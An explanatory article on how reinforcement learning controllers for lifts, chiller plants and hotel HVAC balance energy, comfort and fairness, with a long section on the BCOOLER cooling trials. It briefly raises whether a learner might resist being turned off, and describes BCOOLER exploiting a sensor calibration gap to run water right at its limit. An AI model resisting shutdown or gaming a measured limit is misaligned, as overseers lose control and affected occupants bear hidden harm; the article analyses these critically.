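# Trade-offs between stakeholders in deployed reinforcement learning controllers

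## How a controller's objective combines competing goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical score. Companies and road agencies now use it to run physical systems and services, including chillers in commercial buildings, speed-limit signs above a motorway, a distillation tower in a chemical plant and the matching of ride-hailing drivers to passengers. These systems have several conflicting goals, such as short waits, low energy use, safety and fair treatment. Pursuing one goal often benefits some people at the expense of others. For example, a landlord pays for the electricity that a building's lifts use, while tenants and visitors wait longer if the lifts are slow. Someone has to decide how much extra waiting is acceptable to save a kilowatt-hour, and a learned controller's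 scoring formula includes that decision even if nobody discussed it.

### What a learned controller does

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads sensors or records and sets equipment, signs or assignments. Lift dispatching has been a test case for learned controllers since the 1990s. In *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) trained a controller for six lifts and fifteen floors at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, using a simulation they built from a log of the building's button presses.

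Whenever someone calls a lift, the controller receives an observation: the floor and direction of the call, the time and day, and the position, speed, load and busyness of every lift. It responds with an action, sending one, two or three of the six lifts (41 possible choices). The simulation then gives numerical rewards, which training aims to maximise over time. Every tenth of a second it subtracts 0.01 for each passenger who is waiting or riding, and another 0.01 for each moving lift. It adds 2 when a passenger boards and 2 when a passenger gets out, and subtracts 10 when a lift stops for a call but has no room. The policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, is a neural network that ten million training steps adjusted towards higher reward.

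A decision that helps now can do harm later, because a lift on its way to the ninth floor is not available to the next caller in the lobby. Training therefore relies on a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a given situation. The value is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet set γ to 0.95 per call, so a reward fourteen calls away counts about half as much as an immediate one. They also tried discounting by elapsed time, but the gaps between calls ranged from a tenth of a second to hours and training became unstable. Discounting per call avoids this instability, but it also means that the controller plans only a short time ahead in the morning rush, when calls are frequent, and a long time ahead at night.

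In simulation, the learned policy cut passengers' times by about two seconds, or 10%, compared with a rule-based method that many ThyssenKrupp lifts still use, but it used more energy. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet attribute this to the balance of the reward terms, which they set by hand using a few constants listed in an appendix. The choice of constants therefore benefited passengers at the expense of whoever pays the electricity bill.

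### The weighted sum and its blind spot

In a hypothetical building, the lifts can run any of three policies, and the owner wants a short mean wait and low energy use. The usual way to combine these goals is to choose the policy with the smallest weighted sum, w × wait + energy. The weight w is the number of kilowatt-hours per hour that counts as much as one second of mean wait.

| Policy | Mean wait | Energy per hour | Sum at w = 0.2 | Sum at w = 0.4 | Sum at w = 0.6 |
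|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 10 kWh | 14.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| B | 30 s | 6 kWh | 12.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| C | 26 s | 8.4 kWh | 13.6 | 18.8 | 24.0 |

The sum favours B when w is below 0.4 and A when w is above 0.4. It never favours C, because C beats A only when w is under about 0.27 and beats B only when w is over 0.6. Yet C has a shorter wait than B and uses less energy than A. All three policies lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which improving on one goal means doing worse on another.

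The reason is visible on a plot of wait against energy. At 26 seconds, the straight line from A to B passes through 7.6 kWh, and C sits above it at 8.4 kWh. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight ruler in from the corner where wait and energy are both lowest until it touches a point. Whatever tilt the weights give the ruler, it meets A or B before C. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing tasks for drones, gives a short general proof that no choice of weights reaches a point on the frontier that lies off the convex hull, the outer boundary that such rulers trace. In practice, an engineer who gradually raises w sees the mean wait drop straight from 30 seconds to 20, and could easily conclude that no compromise exists.

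*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner choosing among three sites. One yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a poorer site yields some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, but that site would not earn the most at any prices per kilo.

Weighted sums are still the default, and the reward behind the Tennessee motorway signs is a weighted sum of three terms. They suit goals that can already be measured in a common unit. If the mine sells everything on an open market, for example, the weights are the prices. They also keep the mathematics easy, because a weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary reward and every standard learning method applies. The computer scientist Richard Sutton went further with his "reward hypothesis", which holds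 that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture everything people mean by goals. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly when one such number, calculated from the current step alone, can express a task with several objectives, and found that for most of these tasks it cannot.

### One goal under a limit on the other

The owner might instead require the controller to keep the mean wait at or below 27 seconds, and then use as little energy as possible. That rule excludes B and picks C over A. The 27-second limit is a constraint, which the controller must respect regardless of the reward. Engineers distinguish hard constraints, which the controller may never break, from soft ones, which only reduce the reward when broken. According to Roijers and colleagues, under a true constraint any policy that misses the limit ranks below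 every policy that meets it, however well it does otherwise.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should state non-negotiable requirements this way instead of including them in a weighted sum. Their smallest example, which has the same structure as the lift problem, is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. Any weight on sin x below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x much further below the limit than necessary. The right answer lies between these two points, and no weight produces it. Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can be slow. In one case they describe, it took seven full training runs to find the weight that removed half of a neural network's connections.

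Their other argument is about accountability, and it seems the stronger one for a system with several stakeholders (anyone whose interests the controller affects, whether or not they have a say in its objective). A tenant can check a limit of "at most 27 seconds" with a stopwatch, and raising it to 32 is a visible decision. Lowering the weight w from 0.5 to 0.3 would lengthen the mean wait by ten seconds but look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still accept that weights may serve better when a goal is only a preference or one aim among several.

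### Alternating between two policies

Randomly alternating between policies A and B can meet the 27-second limit with less energy than policy C. Suppose the controller picks a policy at the start of each hour, choosing A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. If traffic is the same throughout, the mean wait is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27 seconds and the mean energy use is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 kWh per hour, compared with 8.4 for C. Raising A's probability to 0.4 gives a mean wait of 26 seconds, the same as C's, and uses 7.6 kWh per hour. C is therefore not on the Pareto frontier if mixtures count as policies.

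*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for K goals, and any scoring rule under which improving on one goal always raises the score, some mixture of at most K fixed policies is optimal. In terms of long-run averages, weighted sums therefore miss only policies that a mixture could match or beat. But a weight cannot select that mixture, because the policies in it tie with every mixture of them. At w = 0.4, for example, policies A and B and all their mixtures score exactly 18.

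An operator might well refuse the lottery, because the mean wait is 30 seconds in seven hours out of ten and the limit is met only on average over weeks. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases where people care about the average over many runs from cases where each run matters by itself. A commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for late days with early ones, but one whose employer fines lateness has to arrive on time every day. A tenant who rides the lift all year is like the first commuter, and a visitor with one appointment is like the second. People may also object to the randomness itself, which Roijers and colleagues illustrate with a patient whose doctor flips a coin between treatments. A fixed rota of three hours on A and seven on B would remove the randomness and keep the averages,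 but the wait would still exceed the limit during the hours on B. If the operator wants the limit to hold every hour, C is the best policy available, though it uses an extra 1.2 kWh per hour.

### How a multiplier turns a limit into a weight

Most learning methods need a single reward, so engineers usually convert a limit back into a weight, with one difference: an algorithm sets the weight. The device is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. For the lifts, the controller minimises

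energy + λ × (wait − 27), with λ never below zero.

While λ stays fixed, the term −27λ is the same for every policy, so policies rank the same as under the weighted sum with w = λ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of reward, with the policy trained on the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then raises λ whenever the wait is above the limit and lowers it whenever the wait is below.

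Suppose λ starts at 0 and each hour rises by 0.01 for every second the wait is above 27, or falls by 0.01 for every second below. Policy B is best at first, but its wait is 3 seconds too long, so λ rises by 0.03 an hour. After fourteen hours λ reaches 0.42, which is past the switching point, and the controller switches to A. A's wait is 7 seconds inside the limit, so λ drops to 0.35 and B returns. λ then hovers around 0.4. Each hour of A lowers it by 0.07 and each hour of B raises it by 0.03, so the lifts end up spending three hours in ten on A, the same mixture the lottery produced. The value 0.4 is also the energy, in kWh per hour, that relaxing the limit by one second would save, anywhere between 20 and 30 seconds.

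Sources disagree about what this procedure guarantees. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that with unlimited data it converges to the optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, deny that it does so in general. Their example is a patrol task in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves the task perfectly, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that training finds such a policy. They prove a weaker and more useful guarantee. If λ keeps updating while the system runs, the limits hold in the long run and the reward comes close to the best possible, with smaller updates to λ bringing it closer.

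The lift example supports Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, because freezing λ at any moment leaves the building with A alone or B alone, and neither is the answer. Ramirez and colleagues did get a multiplier to settle on the right point in their cosine example, but they had to damp its updates, and x could take any value in a range. Buyers of a controller "trained to respect a limit" should therefore ask whether the multiplier still runs after installation and over what period the limit holds.

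### A strict order of priority

A third approach ranks the goals and uses no exchange rate between them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it as finding all policies that are best on the first goal, then keeping the ones among them that are best on the second, and so on. For the lifts, ranking waiting first selects A. No other policy ties with A on waiting, so energy use doesn't affect the choice, and even a policy with a 20.1-second wait and half the consumption would lose. Ranking energy first selects B.

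Adding a tolerance makes the priority rule less strict. If policies within 7 seconds of the shortest wait count as tied, A and C both pass the first round and C wins on energy. The cut-off is then 27 seconds, the same as the fixed limit, but it moves when the shortest achievable wait changes. If new motors brought that wait down to 15 seconds, the cut-off would tighten to 22, while the fixed limit would stay at 27 and let the owner use the whole improvement to save energy. If the building grew so busy that no policy could achieve 27 seconds, the fixed limit would rule out every policy, but the priority rule would still select one. Skalse and colleagues count it as an advantage that a designer can put safety first without knowing in advance how much is attainable.

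The tolerance needs to be set carefully because one family of the algorithms applies it at every decision, so the losses add up. The total shortfall on the first goal can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, or twenty times the tolerance when γ = 0.95. The other family enforces the ranking with Lagrange multipliers, which act as weights on the goals and keep each higher goal near its best level while the algorithm improves the next.

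### What the units hide

Ramirez and colleagues remark that "a coefficient has no meaning on its own". Choices of weight, unit and scale that look neutral in the code can change whether A or B wins. Suppose the lift engineer gives both goals a weight of 1. With waits in seconds, A scores 30 and B scores 36, so A wins with the lower score. With waits in minutes, A scores 10.3 and B scores 6.5, so B wins. A common way to make the goals comparable is to divide each by its worst value, here 30 for waits and 10 for energy. This is the same as setting w = 0.33, which selects B.

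Each value of w implies a monetary value for passengers' time. Say the lifts carry 300 people an hour and electricity costs €0.25 per kWh. Moving from A to B saves 4 kWh, or €1, and delays those passengers by a combined 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. The switching point of w = 0.4 therefore values an hour of a passenger's time at €1.20. Very few people would openly defend that figure, and setting w to 0.3 implies an even lower one.

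The Amsterdam reward contains judgments of the same kind. It penalizes one moving lift as much as one waiting person, and time spent riding as much as time spent standing in a corridor. The penalty for a full lift stopping for a caller equals that for 100 seconds of one person's waiting. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet do not present these weights as ethical positions, and the weights may be reasonable, but they still determine how people's interests are balanced against each other and against the cost of electricity.

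### Whose wait the average leaves out

Lift controllers most often minimise the average waiting time, according to *Transformer Networks for Predictive Group Elevator Control* (2022). An average can hide large differences between individual waits. Here are three ways of serving five passengers who arrive together.

| Waits in seconds | Mean | Longest | Mean of squares | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
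| 8, 8, 8, 8, 68 | 20 | 68 | 976 | 28.0 |
| 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 | 22 | 26 | 492 | 23.3 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 625 | 25.0 |

Lower is better in every column. The first row has the lowest mean, but one person waits over a minute. The third row has the lowest value for the longest wait, but compared with the second row, it saves the fifth person only one second and makes the other four wait longer. The second row is best on the other two measures.

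The generalised Gini measure is a weighted sum that sorts people by how badly off they are before applying the weights, with the largest weight going to the worst-off person. In the table, the longest wait has a weight of 5/15, the next 4/15, and so on down to 1/15. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses this measure because it satisfies three conditions. Efficiency means that the score rises when someone's outcome improves and nobody is harmed. Impartiality means that swapping two people's outcomes leaves the score unchanged. Equity, or the Pigou-Dalton principle, means that the score rises when some benefit shifts from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

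*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) proposes four axioms and shows that only Nash welfare, which multiplies the stakeholders' payoffs together, satisfies them all. The generalised Gini measure and judging by the worst-off alone both fail. However, under Nash welfare, the loss that a program cannot avoid while it learns grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders. Somebody also still has to choose the axioms, since mathematics can only show which measure follows from them.

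Lift controllers have long been designed to minimise squared waits, the simplest of these corrections. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto trained controllers on this objective in a simulated ten-storey building, reasoning that it would keep waits short while encouraging fair service. In one test, which included some upward traffic that the controllers had not met in training, a learned controller had a mean wait of 16.9 seconds, against 17.9 for a conventional search-based method. But 1.53% of its passengers waited more than a minute, against 0.50% for the conventional method. The two tied exactly on squared waits, so this measure did not reflect the threefold difference in long waits.

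The table also doesn't show whether the same person is always last. If the 68-second wait always falls on the top floor, the owner would notice only by totaling the waits for each floor.

### Four roles

People arguing about "the objective" often fail to distinguish four roles that different people may hold: writing the objective, operating the system, living with its effects, and being able to stop it.

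In the lift example, an engineer at the supplier most likely sets w or the 27-second limit. Hayes and colleagues object that hand-tuning a reward until the behaviour looks acceptable is "putting decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". They would rather have the program compute a set of good policies and let the responsible people choose, as a council might for a reservoir that serves farmers, a power plant and lakeside residents. Roijers and colleagues add that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to state abstract weights. The owner of the lifts, for example, can judge a result of 26 seconds and 8.4 kWh, but probably can't judge whether w should be 0.4. Engineers working on a cooling system had the same difficulty when they could not elicit penalty values.

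The operator is the building manager, who may have very little control over the trade-off. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet note that the weights in their reward are trivial to change but that the controller must then be retrained. A manager who cannot retrain it can only leave it on or switch it off. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues would give the manager more control, because its policy takes λ as an input and the limit appears only in the rule that updates λ. Changing the limit from 27 seconds to 25 should then require no retraining.

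Passengers are affected by a controller's decisions, and their complaints can reveal a goal that nobody wrote down. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that treats a city's pollution as one number. Somebody then looks at a map and finds high levels around a school. The remedy is to split the pollution goal in two, one for the city and one for sensitive places. This depends on someone looking at the map and on the person who writes the objective learning what they found.

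The power to stop the system is also separate and does not work through the reward. An override is a decision by a person or a fixed rule that replaces the learned policy's decision, as when a firefighter turns the key switch in the lobby. A guard is a fixed rule that corrects or blocks the policy's output before it takes effect. A fallback controller is the conventional program that takes over when the learned one fails or someone switches it off. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet suggest adding rules alongside the learned policy to handle fires and lifts under maintenance, which their training did not cover. Passengers usually have no part in writing the objective, running the lifts or holding the override key, though a landlord may do all three.

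## Cooling two commercial buildings: energy against comfort and equipment limits

In its own data centres, Google wrote the learned controller's objective, ran the equipment, owned the servers that would overheat and could switch the controller off. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators then entered by hand. The operators learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but following the recommendations took too much of their time. They asked whether they could have the savings without the work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which controlled the cooling equipment directly.

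Every five minutes, that system's neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system sent the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' list of safety limits, and the data centre's local controls checked it again against their own limits. Operators could switch back to the old rules at any time. Google also kept the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller energy savings in return for reliability. Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to around 30%. These figures are relative to past performance, so they can't fully separate the controller's effect from other changes in those months.

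*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes using a version of this system at two sites where different people held the different roles. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One site was a university, where a single plant cools several buildings. The other was a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand for cooling was less steady than in a data centre because it changed with the number of people inside. Each plant also had several chillers to coordinate.

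### The plant and its reward

A chiller plant makes cold water and pumps it to air handlers around the building, where fans blow air across it. The water comes back warmer, and the chillers move its heat into a second water loop, which cooling towers outside cool by evaporation. Running the towers harder makes the second loop colder, which lets the chillers use less power. Trane's conventional controller, the Sequence of Operations, manages the plant with fixed rules.

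The learned controller, BCOOLER, recommended twelve settings to replace the ones those rules would have chosen. They included the temperature of the water leaving each chiller (40 to 52°F, or about 4 to 11°C), the number of cooling towers and pumps running, and the flow of water to the towers. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use in each five-minute step.

The controller accounts for comfort and wear on the machines only through limits, not through that reward. The reward also leaves out electricity used outside the plant. Warmer chilled water saves power at the chillers but can make the fans inside the building use more, and Luo and colleagues give no figures for the fans' electricity.

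### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Fixed rules first decided how many chillers to run. To protect the machines, a limit prevented chillers from switching on or off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required predicting demand for the next two hours. The learned part of the controller chose the other settings, which required predicting only five to fifteen minutes ahead.

The program first listed candidate combinations of settings. Trying just four values of each continuous setting would produce about ten million combinations, but removing those that broke a limit on the settings left about 100,000. Most were close to the current settings, which allowed fine adjustment, and a few were further away.

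Ten neural networks then evaluated every candidate, using its settings and 50 sensor readings. Each network predicted the plant's average power over the next fifteen minutes and, for each of the 24 limits on sensor readings, the highest or lowest value the sensor would reach. The networks had the same design but started from different random numbers and were trained on the data in a different order, so their predictions tended to differ in situations that were rare in the data. The program used the standard deviation of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

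Suppose the water going to the building must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks predict a peak of 44.6°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the program adds the two, gets 44.9°F and keeps the candidate. If the standard deviation is 0.6°F, the total is 45.2°F, and the program discards the candidate however much energy it would save. It then ranks the remaining candidates by predicted power plus one standard deviation, preferring the lowest total. A candidate at 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW (510 kW in total) ranks above one at 495 kW with a standard deviation of 30 kW (525 kW).

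The program explored instead in 5% of its decisions. For these, it subtracted the deviation, which reverses the order in the example (490 against 465), and picked a candidate at random, with lower totals more likely to be chosen. This favoured settings that might be good but whose results the networks predicted with less certainty. At 288 decisions a day, that is about 14 small experiments daily on an occupied building, all within the predicted limits.

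The team retrained the networks every day. Each day of operation added only about 300 examples, but the facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the conventional controller within a few weeks.

It is debatable how much of this is reinforcement learning, since a controller that looks fifteen minutes ahead is close to one that simply predicts outcomes and picks an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two Trane sites but not Google's data centres, for which it requires a public primary source showing a reinforcement learning controller instead of ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the two core algorithms as similar, so the distinction is small. The case for calling the controller reinforcement learning rests on its daily cycle, in which the controller acts, the team updates the value function with the results, and the next day's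 policy follows from the new predictions.

### Limits in place of penalties

The Trane team chose limits over weights because it found it very hard to get anyone to specify penalty values. A penalty in the reward would have suited the limits on sensor readings in principle, since these could be exceeded slightly. Hard constraints on future readings were no better, because weather and demand are uncertain and no controller could guarantee meeting them. As a compromise, BCOOLER's filter keeps readings within their limits as long as the predictions are right.

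Researchers in this field often choose reward weights by guesswork. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. The paper's own simulations, of a house in Brussels with a heat pump, suggest that strict limits don't remove the guesswork entirely. They compared a weighted comfort penalty with comfort limits enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. The two learned controllers with limits used 30% and 33% more energy than their counterparts at the largest penalty weight on the main scale, and had 11% and 43% less comfort violation. But some simulated weeks began with the house already outside the comfort band, so no policy could reach zero violations. In all ten training runs the multiplier rose to its ceiling of 100 and stayed there, so the ceiling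 was in effect a comfort weight that the researchers had picked.

BCOOLER has a similar setting. The program adds a margin of one standard deviation to each predicted reading before comparing it with the limit. A larger margin would make violations rarer but savings smaller. The engineers chose the margin, and a tenant would have had little chance of knowing about it.

Writing the limits was slow. Facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether something was wrong, but they had never needed to list in advance all the things that could go wrong, let alone express them as inequalities. After many discussions, the list came to 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. One limit on a water temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and others chosen by a manager who might change them later.

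Some of the limits conflicted. In a hypothetical case, one rule might require three pumps at high load while another sets a minimum flow per pump that three pumps together cannot reach. The engineers discovered the actual conflicts when the filters removed every candidate and the program produced no settings. They then traced the conflicts and worked out with Trane and the managers which limits were necessary.

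Other limits were too tight. The engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the Sequence of Operations, the conventional controller, and several times found that it had done something BCOOLER was not allowed to do. Some limits on sensor readings were so strict that both controllers broke them. Trane and the engineers relaxed these limits, which was reasonable because they were stricter than the way the building already ran.

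However, this method only catches limits that are too tight, which produce an empty list or a missed saving. The engineers were looking for both. If a limit is too loose, or nobody thought to set it, plenty of candidates remain and the savings look better, so the problem would probably be noticed only through complaints from people in the building.

### The operator's switch

The Sequence of Operations ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch to accept them. Even then, the management system acted as a guard. It ran its own safety checks and could alter BCOOLER's settings before they reached the equipment.

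The system automatically returned the plant to the conventional rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if a bug or a conflict between limits stopped it from producing settings. Either the engineers or Trane could also remove BCOOLER by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, without having to show that it had broken a rule. After a manual removal, only Trane could switch it back on.

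BCOOLER could not influence the switch through any of its twelve settings, so the experiment did not raise the question of whether a learner might resist being turned off, which is actively debated for language models. The fallback controller was also in good working order, because the experiment put it in charge every other day. Handing a building to a fallback that has sat unused for two years is riskier, because its rules may no longer suit the equipment and the staff may have forgotten how it behaves.

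### Alternating days

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the conventional controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover so that the state left by one controller would not affect the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant spent in each group.

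BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Both controllers kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, at about the same rate.

The comparison matches hours by load, which plants usually calculate from the cooling they deliver. If the team did so too, an hour in which BCOOLER under-cooled the building would be matched with other low-load hours, and the shortfall would not count as savings. The savings therefore probably don't come from simply providing less cooling. For the same reason, though, the savings figures would not show whether tenants got less cooling.

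The conventional controller was a strong baseline because Trane's rules had been tuned as part of preparing the buildings for AI. Luo and colleagues reasonably expect larger savings at an average plant. However, the season may have inflated the measured savings. The trials ran between the warmer and cooler parts of the year, with one site's results covering 19 July to 1 November 2021, and BCOOLER saved most when the weather was cool and the load low. On hot, busy days the equipment runs near its maximum, which leaves less to optimise. A full year in a hot climate could well show smaller savings.

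The system also kept changing during the trials. The team fixed software and the networks received more data, while savings at one site rose over time. The reported percentages are therefore averages over several versions of the system. The team had no time to test which of its many fixes mattered, because each comparison would have required running two versions side by side for weeks.

Luo and colleagues tested only two sites and reported the savings as single numbers. A later field test shows how uncertain such numbers can be. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), researchers heated an occupied house for a month with a learned controller and for another month with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the building. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, the learned controller saved 20.9%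 (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%) and the predictive one saved 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%), so the test doesn't show which saved more. The Trane trials lasted longer and alternated controllers daily, which should have narrowed the range, but we don't know by how much.

According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), people in the data-centre industry still cite Google's larger 2016 figure of up to 40%, though such results are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can expect. The problem described in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) applies less to the Trane trials because they covered each site's whole chiller plant.

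### Networks that ignored the settings

The team began with several months of records from the conventional controller. Because that controller followed fixed rules, it did nearly the same thing whenever conditions were the same. A network can learn to predict energy use from such records using only the weather and the load, and the early networks did. When the engineers changed a setting in the input, the prediction often didn't change. A program that ranks 100,000 candidate settings by such predictions has almost no basis for preferring one to another.

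The standard accuracy score did not reveal the fault because the model's predictions were accurate on the old data. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's predictions with what cooling experts expected. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (around 700 kW), but less at 800 tons. The team turned a few dozen relationships like this into tests, and a new model's combined score on them became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

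The engineers cut the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. In some cases they accepted worse accuracy scores so that the networks would respond correctly to the settings. The predictions still did not reflect some relationships, such as the effect of the condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power. The team finally discarded the conventional controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it, and trained only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control.

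Another Google team had run into the same problem on a data centre's server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues controlled fans and water valves within fixed safe ranges, minimising a weighted sum of fan use, valve use and squared deviations from target temperatures and pressures. Under comparable conditions, a model trained on three hours of deliberate random variation cooled the floor at about 7% lower cost than one trained on a week of ordinary records.

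Both projects suggest that savings depend on experimenting with the real system. On a server floor, the company that benefits also takes the risk, whereas experiments in a building full of shops and flats affect people who may not know about them. The effects of BCOOLER's exploration were probably too small for anyone to notice, because every trial setting had to stay within the limits, but this assumes the limits were right.

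### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

Each chiller used its own thermometer to control the temperature of the water it produced, while a master sensor on the pipe to the building determined whether the water met its limit of 45°F. At one point a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so with a setpoint of 45°F, the master sensor read 43°F. BCOOLER learned to choose a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F, the warmest temperature allowed and the one that took the least energy to produce.

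Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, saying that the controller learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. They may well be right, but BCOOLER had only the sensor readings, and the same readings fit different water temperatures depending on which sensor was wrong.

| Source of the 2°F gap | Master reading at 47°F setpoint | Actual water temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller thermometer reads 2°F too high | 45°F | 45°F |
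| Master sensor reads 2°F too low | 45°F | 47°F |

If the master sensor was faulty, the building received water two degrees warmer than the limit while the logs showed full compliance. Part of the gap between the sensor readings could also have been a real temperature difference, because the sensors sat at slightly different points in the plant.

The limit applied to the master sensor's reading and only indirectly to the water temperature. The old setpoint of 45°F kept the reading two degrees below the limit, so the water would have stayed within the limit even if the sensor read two degrees low. A controller that minimises energy under a limit will use up this margin whenever it can, because running the water even one degree warmer saves money. Once the margin is gone, if the sensor reads low, the water supplied to tenants can exceed the limit by the full error. The automatic removal rule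 presumably relied on the same sensor, so it would have offered little protection. An independent thermometer on the supply pipe, or an alarm when the existing sensors disagree by more than a degree, would be a cheap safeguard.

The chillers' thermometers and the master sensor both drifted, and technicians sometimes recalibrated them, which made the readings jump overnight. If someone had corrected a chiller's thermometer, a 47°F setpoint would suddenly have produced a master reading of 47°F, and the controller would have needed to adapt. Mineral deposits and dirt also slowly made the chillers less efficient until somebody cleaned them. The team found some sensors stuck at one value and others that reported in different units from the limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned cooling controllers elsewhere have performed worse in the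 field when conditions shifted.

### Who spoke for the tenants, the shoppers and the clinic

Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER kept occupants as comfortable as before, and their evidence is that the plant respected the limits set by the building managers. The sensor limits they describe cover water temperatures and flow rates in the plant, not conditions in the rooms people occupy. The facility managers and Trane represented all the occupants, and the paper reports no occupant survey, no count of complaints and no separate results for the shops, the flats and the clinic.

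These groups probably wanted different things. A shopper who feels too warm can leave, while a resident has to sleep in the building, and a clinic may need drier air and steadier temperatures than a shoe shop. All of them depended on one plant. If the water is slightly too warm, the air handlers with the least spare capacity will be the first to fall short, and they may serve the same tenant every time, like the top floor in the lift example. A facility manager would know some of this from experience and has good reason to avoid complaints. But the manager also works for whoever benefits from lower energy use, and the paper doesn't say whether any savings reached the tenants.

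Because BCOOLER and conventional control ran on alternating days, the managers could have recorded complaints, room temperatures and humidity by tenant and compared the two sets of days. The tenants would not have known which system was running. The managers could also have asked the clinic to help write a limit for its rooms.

In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller in a mock office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In place of tenants, six mannequins gave off heat on a schedule, and the researchers injected carbon dioxide to imitate breathing. The controller kept the room comfortable in some situations and failed in others. Using mannequins is sensible in early tests of a controller that might fail, but such tests can't show what people would tolerate.

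### A hotel that is still only watching

Live tests like those at the Trane sites have been rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real one. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest systems, a learned controller for the valves that feed chilled water to individual air handlers and fan-coil units in a hotel. It works much closer to the guests than BCOOLER did, but it does not yet control anything. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow on 104 units, calculating and logging valve positions while the existing controls run the hotel.

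Ali and colleagues gave comfort a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. The comfort penalty grows as a space moves away from its target temperature but stops growing at 2°C, so a space 5°C too warm gets the same penalty as one 2°C too warm. One simulated training run spent between 11% and 51% of its steps beyond that point. A bonus for using less energy than a target amount would have rewarded the controller for keeping a valve shut while the room heated up, so the team set the bonus to zero. They also dropped the energy goal for fan-coil units, which in hotels usually serve single rooms.

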